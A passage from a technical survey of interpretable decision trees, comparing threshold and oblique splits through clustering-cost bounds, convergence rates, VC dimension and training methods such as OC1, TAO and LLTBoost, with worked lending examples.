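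The full construction has a large number d of attributes, and each centre except the all-no one has yeses on s of them, chosen at random. After h tests, a share of about e^(−hs/d) of those centres remains, so removing all of them requires hs/d to be about ln k. Each test displaces one case, which adds about s to the cost. The extra cost is therefore about hs and the original cost is d, so the ratio of the two is hs/d, or about ln k.

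A displaced case adds far more to the cost when distances are squared. Suppose k centres take the values 1 to k on every attribute, in a separate random order for each attribute. For each attribute, every centre has one case a unit above it and one a unit below, and many more cases lie exactly on the centre. With d attributes, the original cost is 2dk. Any threshold that separates centres passes between two neighbouring values and cuts two cases off from their centres. When d is large, every other centre is at a squared distance of about dk²/6 from these cases. The first cut alone therefore adds about k/6 times the original cost, wherever it falls. Under k-medians, the same cut would add only about a third of the original cost.

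Gupta and colleagues proved that later cuts can't multiply this loss by another factor of ln k, because cuts that cause a large loss also tend to divide the centres fairly evenly, so the later losses shrink quickly.

The order-k ratio for k-means also depends on having many attributes and exactly k leaves. Gupta and colleagues cite a bound by Charikar and Hu of k^(1−2/d) times a power of ln k, where d is the number of attributes, so the power of k disappears when there are two. They also cite a result by Makarychev and Shan that allowing 10 per cent more leaves reduces the ratio to order ln² k × ln ln k.

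### Reaching the bound without chance

Random Thresholds meets the k-medians bound of 1 + H(k − 1) only on average. In 2026 an autonomous research agent called Algorithmist proved that a deterministic method can always meet it. Some of the agent's components propose algorithms and proofs, and others review them (Kulkarni, 2026, *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*). The proof shows that the search for an optimal tree can be limited to a finite list of critical thresholds. Dynamic programming, which solves each smaller subproblem once and reuses the answer, then finds the best tree. This tree meets the bound because its cost is no higher than the average cost of the random trees. The running time is polynomial if either the number of clusters or the number of attributes is fixed.

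This is a modest advance, because a 2022 algorithm by Bandyapadhyay and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, already finds the best tree in polynomial time when the number of attributes is fixed. When the number of clusters is fixed, a program could try every tree, since n cases allow at most n − 1 different cuts per attribute. Gupta and colleagues proved that when both numbers can grow, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cost within about ½ ln k times that of the best tree, unless P = NP. A fast deterministic method might still meet the 1 + H(k − 1) bound, which compares the tree with unrestricted clustering. In *SPEX*, Argov and Wagner (2025) knew of no guarantee for such a method better than order k.

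### Oblique trees remove the price but need more leaves

Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), in *Optimal Interpretable Clustering Using Oblique Decision Trees*, showed that an oblique tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. Testing whether a case is closer to centre 1 than to centre 2 is an oblique split, because the border between the two centres' regions is straight. The tree compares the first two centres, then compares the nearer one with the third, and so on, until it finds the nearest centre after k − 1 comparisons.

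Each sequence of answers needs its own path, so the tree has up to 2^(k−1) leaves, which is four for three clusters and 512 for ten. The ten-cluster tree repeats only 45 different comparisons, however. An oblique tree with one leaf per cluster generally cannot reproduce the clusters exactly, so this result does not eliminate the loss at equal size. The result also does not carry over directly to k-medians, where the borders between clusters can bend.

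Argov and Wagner object that oblique cuts arguably make the clustering less explainable, so they use only threshold trees. The objection is strong for the exact tree, in which a comparison usually gives some weight to every attribute. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán don't recommend it for practical use either. They propose smaller, sparse oblique trees with some extra clustering cost.

### Costs and clusters in real data

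Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán compared these sparse trees with threshold trees on real data. The table shows how much each tree's cost exceeds that of ordinary k-means. For the three image data sets, the oblique tree listed is one that roughly matches the larger threshold tree.

| Data | Attributes | Clusters | Best threshold tree with one leaf per cluster | Larger threshold tree | Sparse oblique tree |
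|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (census records) | 103 | 10 | 0.59% | 0.00% (37 leaves) | not tested |
| FIFA19 (footballers) | 80 | 10 | 4.25% | 1.70% (39 leaves) | not tested |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 784 | 10 | 11.54% | 1.81% (1,024 leaves) | 1.50% (12 leaves, 66 attributes per split) |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) | 784 | 10 | 17.28% | 1.75% (1,024 leaves) | 1.74% (11 leaves, 80 attributes per split) |
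| Letter (measurements of letter images) | 16 | 26 | 27.78% | 2.89% (1,024 leaves) | 2.75% (64 leaves, 12 attributes per split) |

The largest of these ratios, 1.28, is much smaller than the worst case, which grows in proportion to k. The oblique trees use many fewer leaves, but a split on 80 pixels is not easy to read, and one that uses 12 of 16 attributes is not sparse.

A tree can reproduce the clusters poorly even when it raises the cost only slightly. If cases are widely scattered around every centre, most of the cost is present however the cases are assigned. On one collection of documents, using a version of k-means suited to text, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán found that assigning clusters at random raised the cost by only 5.8 per cent.

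Argov and Wagner measured agreement between clusterings instead, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement. They tested a threshold-tree method by Esfandiari and colleagues with one leaf per cluster. Its agreement with k-means was 1 on breast-cancer data with two clusters, 0.78 on measurements of dry beans and 0.77 on iris flowers. It fell to 0.42 on MNIST, 0.39 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.16 on newsgroup messages. In the last three data sets, the attributes were 512 or 768 numbers computed by neural networks. On the newsgroup messages, agreement with the true topics was 0.50 for k-means and 0.12 for the tree.

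Some of the loss on real data comes from the learning method. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that training an ordinary classification tree on k-means cluster labels can fail badly. In their example, two large clusters lie side by side, and a third consists of two distant cases, one far above each large cluster. A standard tree first separates the large clusters, because that classifies the most cases correctly. This also splits the distant pair, and with only three leaves, at least one of the two must share a leaf with a large cluster. The clustering cost then grows without limit as the pair moves away, which a tree can avoid by cutting off the pair first. In Argov and Wagner's tests, CART trained on k-means labels did about as well as the specialised method on most of the small data sets but much worse on the large ones, with an agreement of 0.23 on MNIST. *ExplainCC* (2026) reports a similar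 failure in correlation clustering, a different clustering problem, even for trees with the best possible classification accuracy.

Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, cite measurements by Frost and colleagues in which the cost ratio was also close to 1 on several real data sets, and offer an explanation. For each pair of clusters, they find the attribute that best separates the two centres and divide the gap by the typical deviation on that attribute. The lowest result over all pairs is the data's explainability-to-noise ratio. If extreme values are rare enough, a high explainability-to-noise ratio guarantees a threshold tree with a k-medians cost close to that of the original clusters.

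The guarantee requires very wide gaps. For five equally common clusters whose deviations follow a double-exponential distribution, the theorem limits the extra cost to 27 per cent at a ratio of 40, but at a ratio of 10 its bound is weaker than the general bound of 3.08. The gap must also appear on a single attribute. Two clusters that differ by one typical deviation on each of 100 independent attributes are easy to tell apart by adding up the attributes, but their ratio is only 1, which is too low for a useful guarantee.

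## Statistical theory: how much data each kind of split needs

The results on size and cost assume that the boundary or the cluster centres are known. A learning program has only a sample of cases, usually with noisy outcomes, and the more leaves a tree has, the fewer cases there are to estimate each prediction. A model that needs many boxes to follow a slope therefore needs more data. Statisticians have worked out how much more for several kinds of tree.

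### Convergence rates and ridge functions

Suppose the lender wants to predict what share of a loan each applicant will repay. The average share among applicants with attributes x is f(x), and individual shares vary around it. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the prediction and f(x), averaged over applicants. A *convergence rate* describes how fast this error shrinks as the number of training cases, n, grows. At a rate of n^(−1/2), for instance, quadrupling the data halves the error.

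The achievable rate depends on what one assumes about f. A common assumption is that f is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. One simple method scales each of the d attributes to run from 0 to 1, cuts the space into boxes with sides of length h, and predicts the average outcome in each box. Because f varies inside each box, the predictions have a squared error of order h² (the *bias*). Each box contains only about nh^d cases, so noise in the averages adds an error of order 1/(nh^d) (the *variance*). Widening the boxes increases the bias but reduces the variance. The two balance when h is about n^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a total error of order n^(−2/(d+2)). No method can guarantee a faster rate for every Lipschitz function, so statisticians call this the *minimax* rate.

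At that rate, halving the error takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as much data. The factor is 2.8 with one attribute and 64 with ten.

A *ridge function* depends on the attributes only through one or a few weighted sums of them. If repayment depends only on income minus twice the debt, f has one relevant direction, however many other attributes the lender records. If that direction is known, it is enough to split on that one weighted sum. Splitting each of ten attributes into ten intervals gives ten billion boxes, whereas splitting one weighted sum into ten intervals gives ten slabs. With s relevant directions, the minimax rate becomes n^(−2/(s+2)). For one relevant direction among ten attributes, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data instead of 64 times.

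### Trees with random cuts

A trained tree is hard to analyse because its cuts depend on the data, so theorists often study trees that cut at random. The *Mondrian process*, named after the painter Piet Mondrian, is one way to generate such trees.

1. Start with the whole space as one box and set a time limit λ.
2. Draw a random waiting time, which tends to be shorter for larger boxes. If it runs past the limit, keep the box as it is.
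3. Otherwise pick an attribute, with probability proportional to the box's length on that attribute, and cut at a random point along it.
4. Repeat inside both parts with the time that remains.

Each final box becomes a leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in it. The outcomes do not affect the choice of cuts. A Mondrian forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

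*Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests* (Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet, 2018) proves that a Mondrian tree with lifetime parameter λ and d attributes has (1 + λ)^d leaves on average, which is 100 for two attributes and λ = 9. It also proves that both trees and forests reach the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions if λ grows in proportion to n^(1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples.

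Forests do better than single trees when the slope of f also changes gradually. In a single tree, a leaf usually extends further to one side of a given case than to the other, so its average is a little too high or too low. Averaging many trees largely cancels these errors, and away from the edges of the data the rate improves to n^(−4/(d+4)). A single Mondrian tree does not reach this rate even for f(x) = 1 + x, which has only one attribute.

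The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error at each rate.

| Attributes, or relevant directions | Any Lipschitz function | Smoother function, with a forest |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 64 |

### Random cuts along the relevant directions

An *oblique Mondrian tree* computes weighted sums of the attributes and then runs the Mondrian process on those sums. O'Reilly (2024), in *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests*, proved that these trees can reach the rate n^(−2/(s+2)), where s is the number of relevant directions, however many attributes there are.

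The result requires good estimates of the directions. Each split direction can be drawn as an arrow whose length sets how often the tree cuts that way. The lengths add up to 1. Part of each arrow may point away from the relevant directions, and O'Reilly's ε limits the total length of these stray parts. If the true direction is income minus twice the debt and the tree cuts along income minus 1.8 times the debt, the stray part is about 4 per cent of the arrow. The tree reaches the faster rate if ε shrinks at least as quickly as n^(−1/(s+2)) and the arrows continue to cover every relevant direction. With one relevant direction, this means ε at least halves each time the data grow eightfold.

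Even with less accurate directions, the error shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+2)) as long as ε tends to zero, though the gain may be small. For smoother functions, oblique forests can reach an error rate of n^(−4/(s+4)) away from the edges, under similar conditions and with split directions at right angles to one another.

O'Reilly's theorem takes the directions as given, so the rate does not include the data needed to find them. Several methods can estimate them, but the theorem guarantees nothing when the estimates are poor.

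### A lower bound for threshold trees

O'Reilly also asked whether a tree restricted to threshold cuts could get the same benefit by cutting some attributes more often than others. In a weighted Mondrian tree, each attribute i has a weight ωᵢ that sets how often the tree cuts it. O'Reilly's Theorem 15 covers the simplest ridge function, a linear one, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, when every coefficient is nonzero and the cases are spread evenly over the unit cube.

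Write hᵢ for 1/(λωᵢ), which is how far a leaf extends on average to either side of a case along attribute i, ignoring the edges. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the published bound is

error ≥ ½ Σ aᵢ²hᵢ²(1 − 2hᵢ − hᵢ²) + σ² / (n·h₁h₂…h_d/2^d + 1).

The sum is the bias. The average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre, so a tree's error on a case comes from the case being off-centre in its leaf. Along attribute i, the squared distance from the centre averages about hᵢ²/2, which gives ½aᵢ²hᵢ². The bracket corrects for leaves that reach the edge of the cube.

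The remaining term, the variance, depends on how many cases share a leaf. The average leaf has a volume of about 2^d × h₁h₂…h_d, so the formula should multiply the product by 2^d instead of dividing by it. This correction changes a constant but not the rate.

Changing the weights cannot improve the rate. Each leaf must hold many cases to keep the variance down, so the product of the hᵢ cannot be too small. Making leaves narrower on one attribute therefore means making them wider on another, which adds bias because f depends on every attribute. For a given product, the bias is smallest when all the aᵢhᵢ are equal, and it is then proportional to the product raised to the power 2/d. Balancing this against the variance gives the rate n^(−2/(d+2)) again.

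The 64-fold figure therefore applies to a single weighted Mondrian tree when f is linear and all ten attributes have non-zero coefficients. An oblique Mondrian tree with a good enough estimate of the one relevant direction needs 2.8 times the data.

The theorem has two limits. First, threshold cuts are enough if f depends on only s of the original attributes. O'Reilly proved that a weighted Mondrian tree then reaches n^(−2/(s+2)), provided the weights on the irrelevant attributes shrink fast enough. Second, the lower bound covers single trees but not forests. A linear function is smooth, so the faster forest rate of Mourtada and colleagues applies to it. At that rate, halving the error with ten attributes takes at most about 11 times as much data, compared with at most about 2.4 times for O'Reilly's oblique forest with one relevant direction. Without a lower bound for axis-aligned forests,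 these figures don't establish how much more data they need than oblique forests.

The rates are also a loose guide to readable models, because they apply to trees that grow with the data. At the best balance of bias and variance, a Mondrian tree has on the order of n^(d/(d+2)) leaves. With a million cases and ten attributes, that is about 100,000 leaves, compared with about 100 slabs for one relevant direction. Capping the tree at 20 leaves to keep it readable stops the bias from shrinking, however much data is added. The number of leaves a boundary requires, counted earlier, then matters more than the convergence rate.

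### Threshold trees with the best possible boxes

A Mondrian tree chooses its cuts without using the outcomes, while CART looks for the cuts that best separate them. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved that CART's more careful cutting does not remove the disadvantage, at least for *honest* trees, in which one sample determines the boxes and a separate sample supplies the averages.

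Their theorem covers any function f that is a sum of smooth functions, one for each of s relevant attributes, including linear functions. Even if someone with exact knowledge of f chooses the boxes, the error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of training examples.

The proof begins with a lower limit on the error of any such tree, which is the variation of f inside the boxes plus σ²/(2n) for every leaf. For linear functions, Tan and colleagues then use information theory to find how few boxes can keep the variation small. Assigning a case to a box compresses its attributes into a box number, and a known formula gives the least information such a code must carry to reach a given accuracy. With too few boxes, the box number carries too little information to describe the attributes that accurately.

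Methods designed for additive functions do far better. With enough data, their error is of order s/n^(2/3), so halving it takes 2.8 times as much data, however many attributes matter. These methods estimate each attribute's curve from all the cases, whereas a tree estimates each leaf's average only from the cases in that leaf. Tan and colleagues therefore blame trees' larger error on averaging within leaves, not on the greedy choice of cuts.

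This suggests that the threshold condition itself is less to blame. An additive ensemble of one-condition rules is also a sum of step functions, one for each attribute, and the theorem does not apply to it. Oblique splits do not always help a tree, either. The sum of squares x₁² + … + x_s² has s relevant directions, so O'Reilly's guarantee for an oblique tree is n^(−2/(s+2)), the same rate as for the best boxes. Oblique splits help when attributes act through a few weighted sums. Adding points helps when each attribute makes its own contribution, and linear functions meet both conditions.

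Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 attributes, of which 10 or 20 were relevant. The theoretical limit on the exponent is 0.17 with 10 relevant attributes and 0.09 with 20. Honest CART trees came close to both limits, although CART isn't guaranteed to find the best boxes. Ordinary CART, which uses the same cases to choose the boxes and compute the averages, had larger errors, but they fell at a similar rate as the data grew. Random forests of threshold trees improved much faster but still fell well short of the best rate for additive functions. The theory thus describes single trained trees well on this kind of target, but it overstates the disadvantage of large ensembles.

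### Oblique trees grown greedily

The main result for trained oblique trees is an upper bound. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2023) studies the oblique version of CART, which at each node looks for the weighted sum of attributes and the threshold that most reduce the squared error. The paper proves an *oracle inequality*, a guarantee that compares the learned model with the best approximation someone who knew f could choose.

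The comparison is with sums of ridge functions, a family that includes neural networks with one hidden layer. Let g be any function in this family, and let V(g) measure how much its component curves rise and fall in total. For a tree of depth K with at most M non-zero weights per split, and for outcomes within a fixed range,

error ≤ 2 × [‖f − g‖² + V(g)²/(κPK) + C·2^K·M·log(nd/M)/n].

Here ‖f − g‖² is the average squared difference between f and g, and C is a constant. With probability at least P, the search for splits achieves at least a fraction κ of the largest possible reduction in error. The guarantee therefore holds for imperfect searches, provided P does not fall towards zero. The last term accounts for noise and grows with the number of leaves, 2^K. A more general version allows unbounded outcomes if extreme values are exponentially rare.

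The guarantee is weak because the middle term shrinks only in inverse proportion to the depth, while the noise term doubles with each level. The best depth K is proportional to log n, which gives an error of order 1/log n even when f belongs to the family. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of cases, for example from a thousand to a million.

Cattaneo and colleagues obtain much faster rates under three further assumptions:

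- Every node finds the best possible oblique split, a problem that is NP-hard.
- No leaf holds far more than its share of the cases.
- The variation of f within leaves stays under control as the tree deepens, to a degree measured by a number q above 2.

Up to logarithmic factors, the error is then of order (d/n)^(2/(2+q)). When q is close to 2, this is nearly (d/n)^(1/2), the rate that Andrew Barron proved for neural networks in 1994. When q is as large as d, the error falls with n only as fast as the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions, so the advantage disappears. Cattaneo and colleagues verify the condition on q only for a single attribute, and they expect q to be at most d for smooth functions. Their claim that oblique trees can match neural networks depends on favourable partitions that no one can guarantee in advance.

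The oracle inequality also gives oblique trees no advantage on a linear target. Threshold trees satisfy a version of it in which g must be a sum of functions, one per attribute. A linear function has this form, and V(g) is the same whether the function is treated as one function of a weighted sum of the attributes or as d separate linear terms. The bound is smaller for the threshold tree because M = 1 and the search for the best split is exact. Oblique trees gain from the inequality only when the target is not additive, for example when repayment falls sharply once income minus twice the debt drops below some level.

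The lower bounds cover random or ideally partitioned threshold trees, and the upper bounds for greedy oblique trees either converge very slowly or require strong assumptions. Neither set of results proves that a greedily grown oblique tree beats an ordinary CART tree on the same sample.

### Small samples and the freedom to fit noise

With little data, the flexibility of an oblique split can be a disadvantage. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a family of conditions. It is the largest number of cases, placed as favourably as possible, from which the conditions can pick out every possible subset.

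A single oblique split on d attributes has VC dimension d + 1. With ten attributes, an oblique split can almost always separate 11 applicants into the approved and the refused, even if the lender decided by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to those 11 is no evidence that the split will predict the decision on the next applicant.

A threshold on a single attribute is much less flexible than an oblique split. Each attribute puts the cases in order, and a condition such as "income is at most 40,000" can pick out only those with the lowest values. One attribute therefore yields at most one group of any given size. Picking out every group that contains half the cases requires a different attribute for each group, and the number of such groups grows exponentially with the number of cases. Gey (2012), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts*, used this argument to show that the VC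 dimension of a single threshold grows only like log₂ d, where d is the number of attributes. It is 5 for ten attributes and 8 for a hundred, compared with 11 and 101 for an oblique split.

In a standard bound that Gey quotes, the part of the error due to a limited sample is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of cases. With ten attributes, an oblique split needs about 2.2 times as many cases as a threshold on one attribute to keep that part equally small. With a hundred attributes, it needs about 13 times as many. Much of the oblique split's extra freedom goes into weights on attributes that may be irrelevant. Learners whose results don't change when the data are rotated have the same weakness.

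This comparison applies only to individual splits, not to whole models. An axis-aligned box in d dimensions has a VC dimension of 2d, a standard result that Despres (2014) cites in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of cubes in ℝ^d*. With ten attributes, a rule that sets lower and upper thresholds on every attribute therefore has a VC dimension of 20, compared with 11 for one oblique split. If one oblique split can replace several boxes, the oblique model may be the less flexible of the two.

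The noise term in the oracle inequality shows roughly how many fewer leaves a tree must have to offset extra weights in its splits. With 1,000 cases and ten attributes, a tree whose splits use all ten attributes has 7.5 times the noise term of a threshold tree of the same depth. Since each level doubles the number of leaves, the oblique tree has to be about three levels shallower to offset the difference. If each split uses only two attributes, the factor is 1.8, and one level fewer is enough.

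## How oblique splits and other feature transformations are learned

The guarantees for oblique trees depend on finding good splits, which is hard. A program can try every useful threshold condition, but with many attributes it can't try every oblique split. Practical methods either search only some of the splits or replace the number of errors with a quantity that is easier to minimise.

### The number of possible splits

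Two splits are equivalent during training if they divide the training cases the same way. With 100 cases, an attribute has at most 99 gaps between neighbouring values, and every threshold within a gap gives the same split. Four attributes therefore have at most 396 distinct threshold splits. CART sorts the cases on each attribute and checks every distinct split.

Murthy and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of distinct oblique splits of n cases with d attributes, which is 2^d times the number of ways to choose d cases out of n. Any d cases determine a flat boundary that passes through them, as two points determine a line. Shifting or tilting this boundary slightly can put each of the d cases on either side, which gives 2^d splits for each choice of d cases.

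| Cases | Attributes | Threshold splits, at most | Oblique splits, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 | 198 | 19,800 |
| 100 | 4 | 396 | 63 million |
| 100 | 10 | 990 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The bound counts many splits more than once. For 100 cases and four attributes, a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives a maximum of about 3.9 million distinct splits. A computer can check that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

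Murthy and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by David Heath that finding the oblique split with the fewest misclassified cases is NP-hard, so no method can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty arises only when the number of attributes can grow and no split separates the classes perfectly. With four attributes, n cases have only on the order of n⁴ distinct splits, and if a perfect split exists, linear programming finds one quickly.

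Even a fairly good split is hard to find in the worst case. Good and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Guruswami and Raghavendra, which proved that even when some split classifies 99 per cent of the cases correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that gets 51 per cent right. Real data are usually much easier to split than the data in such proofs, and ordinary logistic regression often finds a good split.

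A different objective can also remove the difficulty. Murthy and colleagues note that linear programming can minimise the total distance of misclassified cases from the boundary, if distance is measured along one attribute. The resulting split may differ from the one that misclassifies the fewest cases, because one error far from the boundary can outweigh several close to it.

Choosing several splits together is harder still. Blum and Rivest showed in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an oblique tree with three leaves can classify all the training cases correctly, even if every attribute is binary. Finding the smallest threshold tree is also NP-hard, but dynamic programming can do it in polynomial time when the number of attributes is fixed. In 1994 Murthy and colleagues knew of no equivalent for oblique trees and, like most later researchers, built their trees one split at a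 time.

### Adjusting one weight at a time

Their system, OC1, changes one weight while holding the others fixed, an idea from the original CART book. Suppose the lender's current split has the form "income + w × debt is at least 10", in thousands of dollars. Each applicant's critical value is the lowest w at which they pass. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, it is (10 − 40)/20, or −1.5. For three approved applicants with incomes of 45, 40 and 60 and debts of 5, 10 and 20, the critical values are −7, −3 and −2.5. For two refused applicants with incomes of 40 and 35 and debts of 20 and 25, they are −1.5 and −1. Any w between −2.5 and −1.5 classifies all five correctly, and OC1 takes the midpoint, −2.

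So finding the best value for one weight is the same computation as finding the best threshold on one attribute. OC1 sorts the critical values and tries a value in each gap between them. It follows these steps at each node of the tree.

1. Find the best threshold split and start from there.
2. Adjust each weight in turn until no single change reduces the *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the classes are on each side.
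3. Choose a random direction in which to change all the weights together, and find the best distance to move. If this reduces the impurity, go back to step 2. After five failed attempts, stop.
4. Start again from a random split. After 20 starts in all, keep the best result.
5. Use the oblique split only if it beats the best threshold split.

The random moves are necessary because the search can get stuck at a split where changing any one weight makes it worse but changing two together would improve it. In tests by Murthy and colleagues, even one random move improved accuracy on every data set, while the benefit of extra starts levelled off after about 20 to 50. The worst-case running time is only about log n times that of a threshold tree.

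OC1 has no built-in way to make splits sparse, so a split may give weight to every attribute. By default, it uses only threshold splits at nodes where the number of cases is less than twice the number of attributes, because oblique splits tend to fit noise in small samples.

*CART-ELC* (Laack, 2025) avoids getting stuck by exhaustively searching a smaller set of splits. Each split may use at most r attributes, and its boundary must pass through r of the cases. With r = 2, 100 cases and four attributes, there are 4,950 × 6 = 29,700 candidates. The best candidate may not be the best oblique split on two attributes, because cases exactly on the boundary all go to the same side. The number of operations also rises steeply. With 5,000 cases and three attributes, a single split at r = 3 takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and Laack found r values of three or more too slow on most data sets.

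### Refitting a tree of fixed shape

A split that looks best on its own may not suit the splits below it. *Tree alternating optimization* (TAO), which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced in 2018, addresses this by refitting the nodes of a complete tree one level at a time while holding the rest of the tree fixed. The initial tree can come from CART or be a random tree of a chosen depth.

With everything else fixed, a node only has to send each case to the side that will classify it correctly. In the lender's five-leaf tree, for example, the root sends applicants with incomes below 40,000 left, to a refusal, and all others right. Suppose approval is correct whenever income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000.

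| Income | Debt | Correct decision | Result if sent left | Result if sent right | Target for the root |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 2,000 | approve | refuse | approve | right |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | refuse | refuse | approve | left |
| 45,000 | 30,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | none |
| 55,000 | 20,000 | approve | refuse | refuse | none |

The last two applicants get the same result on either side, so they don't affect the root. The others form an ordinary two-class problem with "left" and "right" as the classes. TAO fits a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to this problem, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero to keep the split sparse.

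In this example, the ideal new root is the oblique rule. Every applicant it sends right should be approved, so the next node can send them all to its approval leaf. TAO also prunes nodes that contribute little, which here reduces the tree from five leaves to two.

Each refit must still minimise errors, an NP-hard problem that the linear classifier solves only approximately. Good and colleagues report that TAO's steps never increase the loss but don't guarantee how close the final tree is to the best one. TAO can remove nodes but can't add or rearrange them, so a poor starting shape limits the result.

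### Regrowing the tree on learned features

Good and colleagues remove that limit by regrowing the tree throughout training. Their method learns a feature transformation, such as a table of weights, by repeating two steps. First, it grows a tree on the current variables with a version of CART. Then it holds the tree fixed and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, making many small changes in the direction that lowers the loss. The next tree replaces the old one and may have a different shape.

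Gradient descent does not work on an ordinary tree, because a tiny change in a weight usually moves no case across a threshold, which leaves the predictions unchanged and the gradient at zero. Good and colleagues therefore use a *fuzzy* tree, which treats each value as spread over a range. Suppose the new variable is income minus twice the debt, in thousands, and the threshold is 10. An applicant with an income of 21 and a debt of 5 scores 11. If the tree spreads that score evenly from 7 to 15, 62.5 per cent of it lies above the threshold, so the applicant counts 62.5 per cent towards one branch and 37.5 per cent towards the other. Changing the weight on debt from −2 to −1.9 raises the first share to about 69 per cent. The prediction now changes with the weight, so gradient descent can work.

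If the spread is too narrow, the tree behaves almost like an ordinary one and the gradient is zero or unstable. If it is too wide, the splits hardly separate anything and the tree grows large. A penalty on the weights helps to balance the two, because smaller weights shrink the new variables relative to the spread and make the splits fuzzier, while reducing the loss tends to make them sharper. The penalty also makes the weights sparse. It is heaviest for the variables that affect the most training cases, so the variables a reader sees most often tend to be the simplest.

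The transformation can also be nonlinear. Good and colleagues also learn prototypes, which are typical profiles that the tree compares with each case. A condition then has the form "this applicant is close enough to this profile". On a graph of two attributes, its boundary is a circle or an ellipse.

After training, the fuzzy splits can be converted into ordinary ones, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Training is slow because it grows so many trees. A greedily regrown tree can also be worse than the one it replaces, so a round doesn't always bring an improvement.

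### Choosing an oblique rule by logistic regression

Additive rule ensembles need a different method because their rules overlap and each rule corrects the combined output of the others. *Boosting* builds such an ensemble one rule at a time, choosing each new rule to reduce the remaining errors. In 2025, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* introduced LLTBoost (logistic linear transformation boosting), a version with oblique conditions. Behzadimanesh and colleagues published an improved search in September 2026.

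The gradient of the loss for each case, gᵢ, shows the errors that remain. With a logistic model, gᵢ is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for approved and 0 for refused. An approved applicant with a predicted probability of 0.3 has a gradient of −0.7. A new rule that gives β points to the cases it covers changes the total loss by roughly β times the sum of their gradients. LLTBoost therefore looks for the rule whose covered cases have the largest gradient sum in absolute value.

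Suppose the new rule is to add points. It should then cover cases with negative gradients and leave out those with positive ones.

| Applicant | Outcome | Predicted probability | Gradient | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | approved | 0.9 | −0.1 | cover | 0.1 |
| B | approved | 0.3 | −0.7 | cover | 0.7 |
| C | refused | 0.6 | +0.6 | leave out | 0.6 |
| D | refused | 0.2 | +0.2 | leave out | 0.2 |

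The best conceivable rule covers A and B only and has a score of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. A rule that covers B and D instead has a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. That is 0.8 minus 0.1 for missing A and 0.2 for wrongly including D. The same accounting holds for any rule:

score = best conceivable score − sum of |gᵢ| over the cases on the wrong side.

The best conceivable score does not depend on the rule, so maximising the score means minimising the weighted errors. This makes the search for an oblique condition a classification problem, in which the sign of each gradient gives the class and its size gives the weight. If the rule already has other conditions, the search uses only the cases that satisfy them. For a rule that deducts points, all the targets are reversed. LLTBoost considers a rule that adds points and one that deducts them, and keeps the one with the larger gradient sum.

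This step is exact, but the resulting problem is still NP-hard. LLTBoost therefore replaces the count of weighted errors with the logistic loss, which a standard program can minimise efficiently. If yᵢ is +1 for cases to cover and −1 for the rest, it chooses the weights w and the threshold t to minimise

Σ |gᵢ| log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ − t))) + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

This is weighted logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. The solution isn't necessarily the split with the highest score, because the logistic loss also depends on how far each case is from the boundary. However, LLTBoost compares candidate rules using their true gradient sums.

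A large penalty λ makes every weight zero, and a small one leaves many non-zero. To get exactly two attributes, LLTBoost uses *bisection*. It tries a value in the middle of a range, moves to the upper half if too many weights are non-zero or to the lower half if too few are, and repeats. Behzadimanesh and colleagues needed fewer than 20 tries on every data set they used. The penalty also shrinks the weights that stay non-zero, so LLTBoost then refits the chosen attributes without the penalty.

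After adding the rule, LLTBoost refits the points for all the rules together, computes new gradients and starts the next round.

### Spending a complexity budget

A rule can use four non-zero weights in one oblique condition, in four threshold conditions, or in some mixture of the two. A program that simply picked the best first condition would tend to choose an oblique one with as many attributes as allowed, because extra weights nearly always improve the fit to the training cases. That would leave few or no weights for other conditions.

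The 2025 version of LLTBoost limits this by adding attributes to a condition one at a time and stopping when the loss on held-out cases no longer falls enough. It then moves on to the next condition and never revises the earlier one. The 2026 version searches the whole rule at each size, from one non-zero weight up to a limit of five.

For the lender, the best rule of size one might be "income is at least 40,000". To reach size two, the program can either refit that condition with two attributes, perhaps as "income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000", or keep it and add a threshold condition such as "debt is at most 15,000". It chooses whichever rule has the larger gradient sum. At size three, it can again enlarge any existing condition or add a new one. It fits an enlarged condition afresh, so the attributes, weights and threshold can all change.

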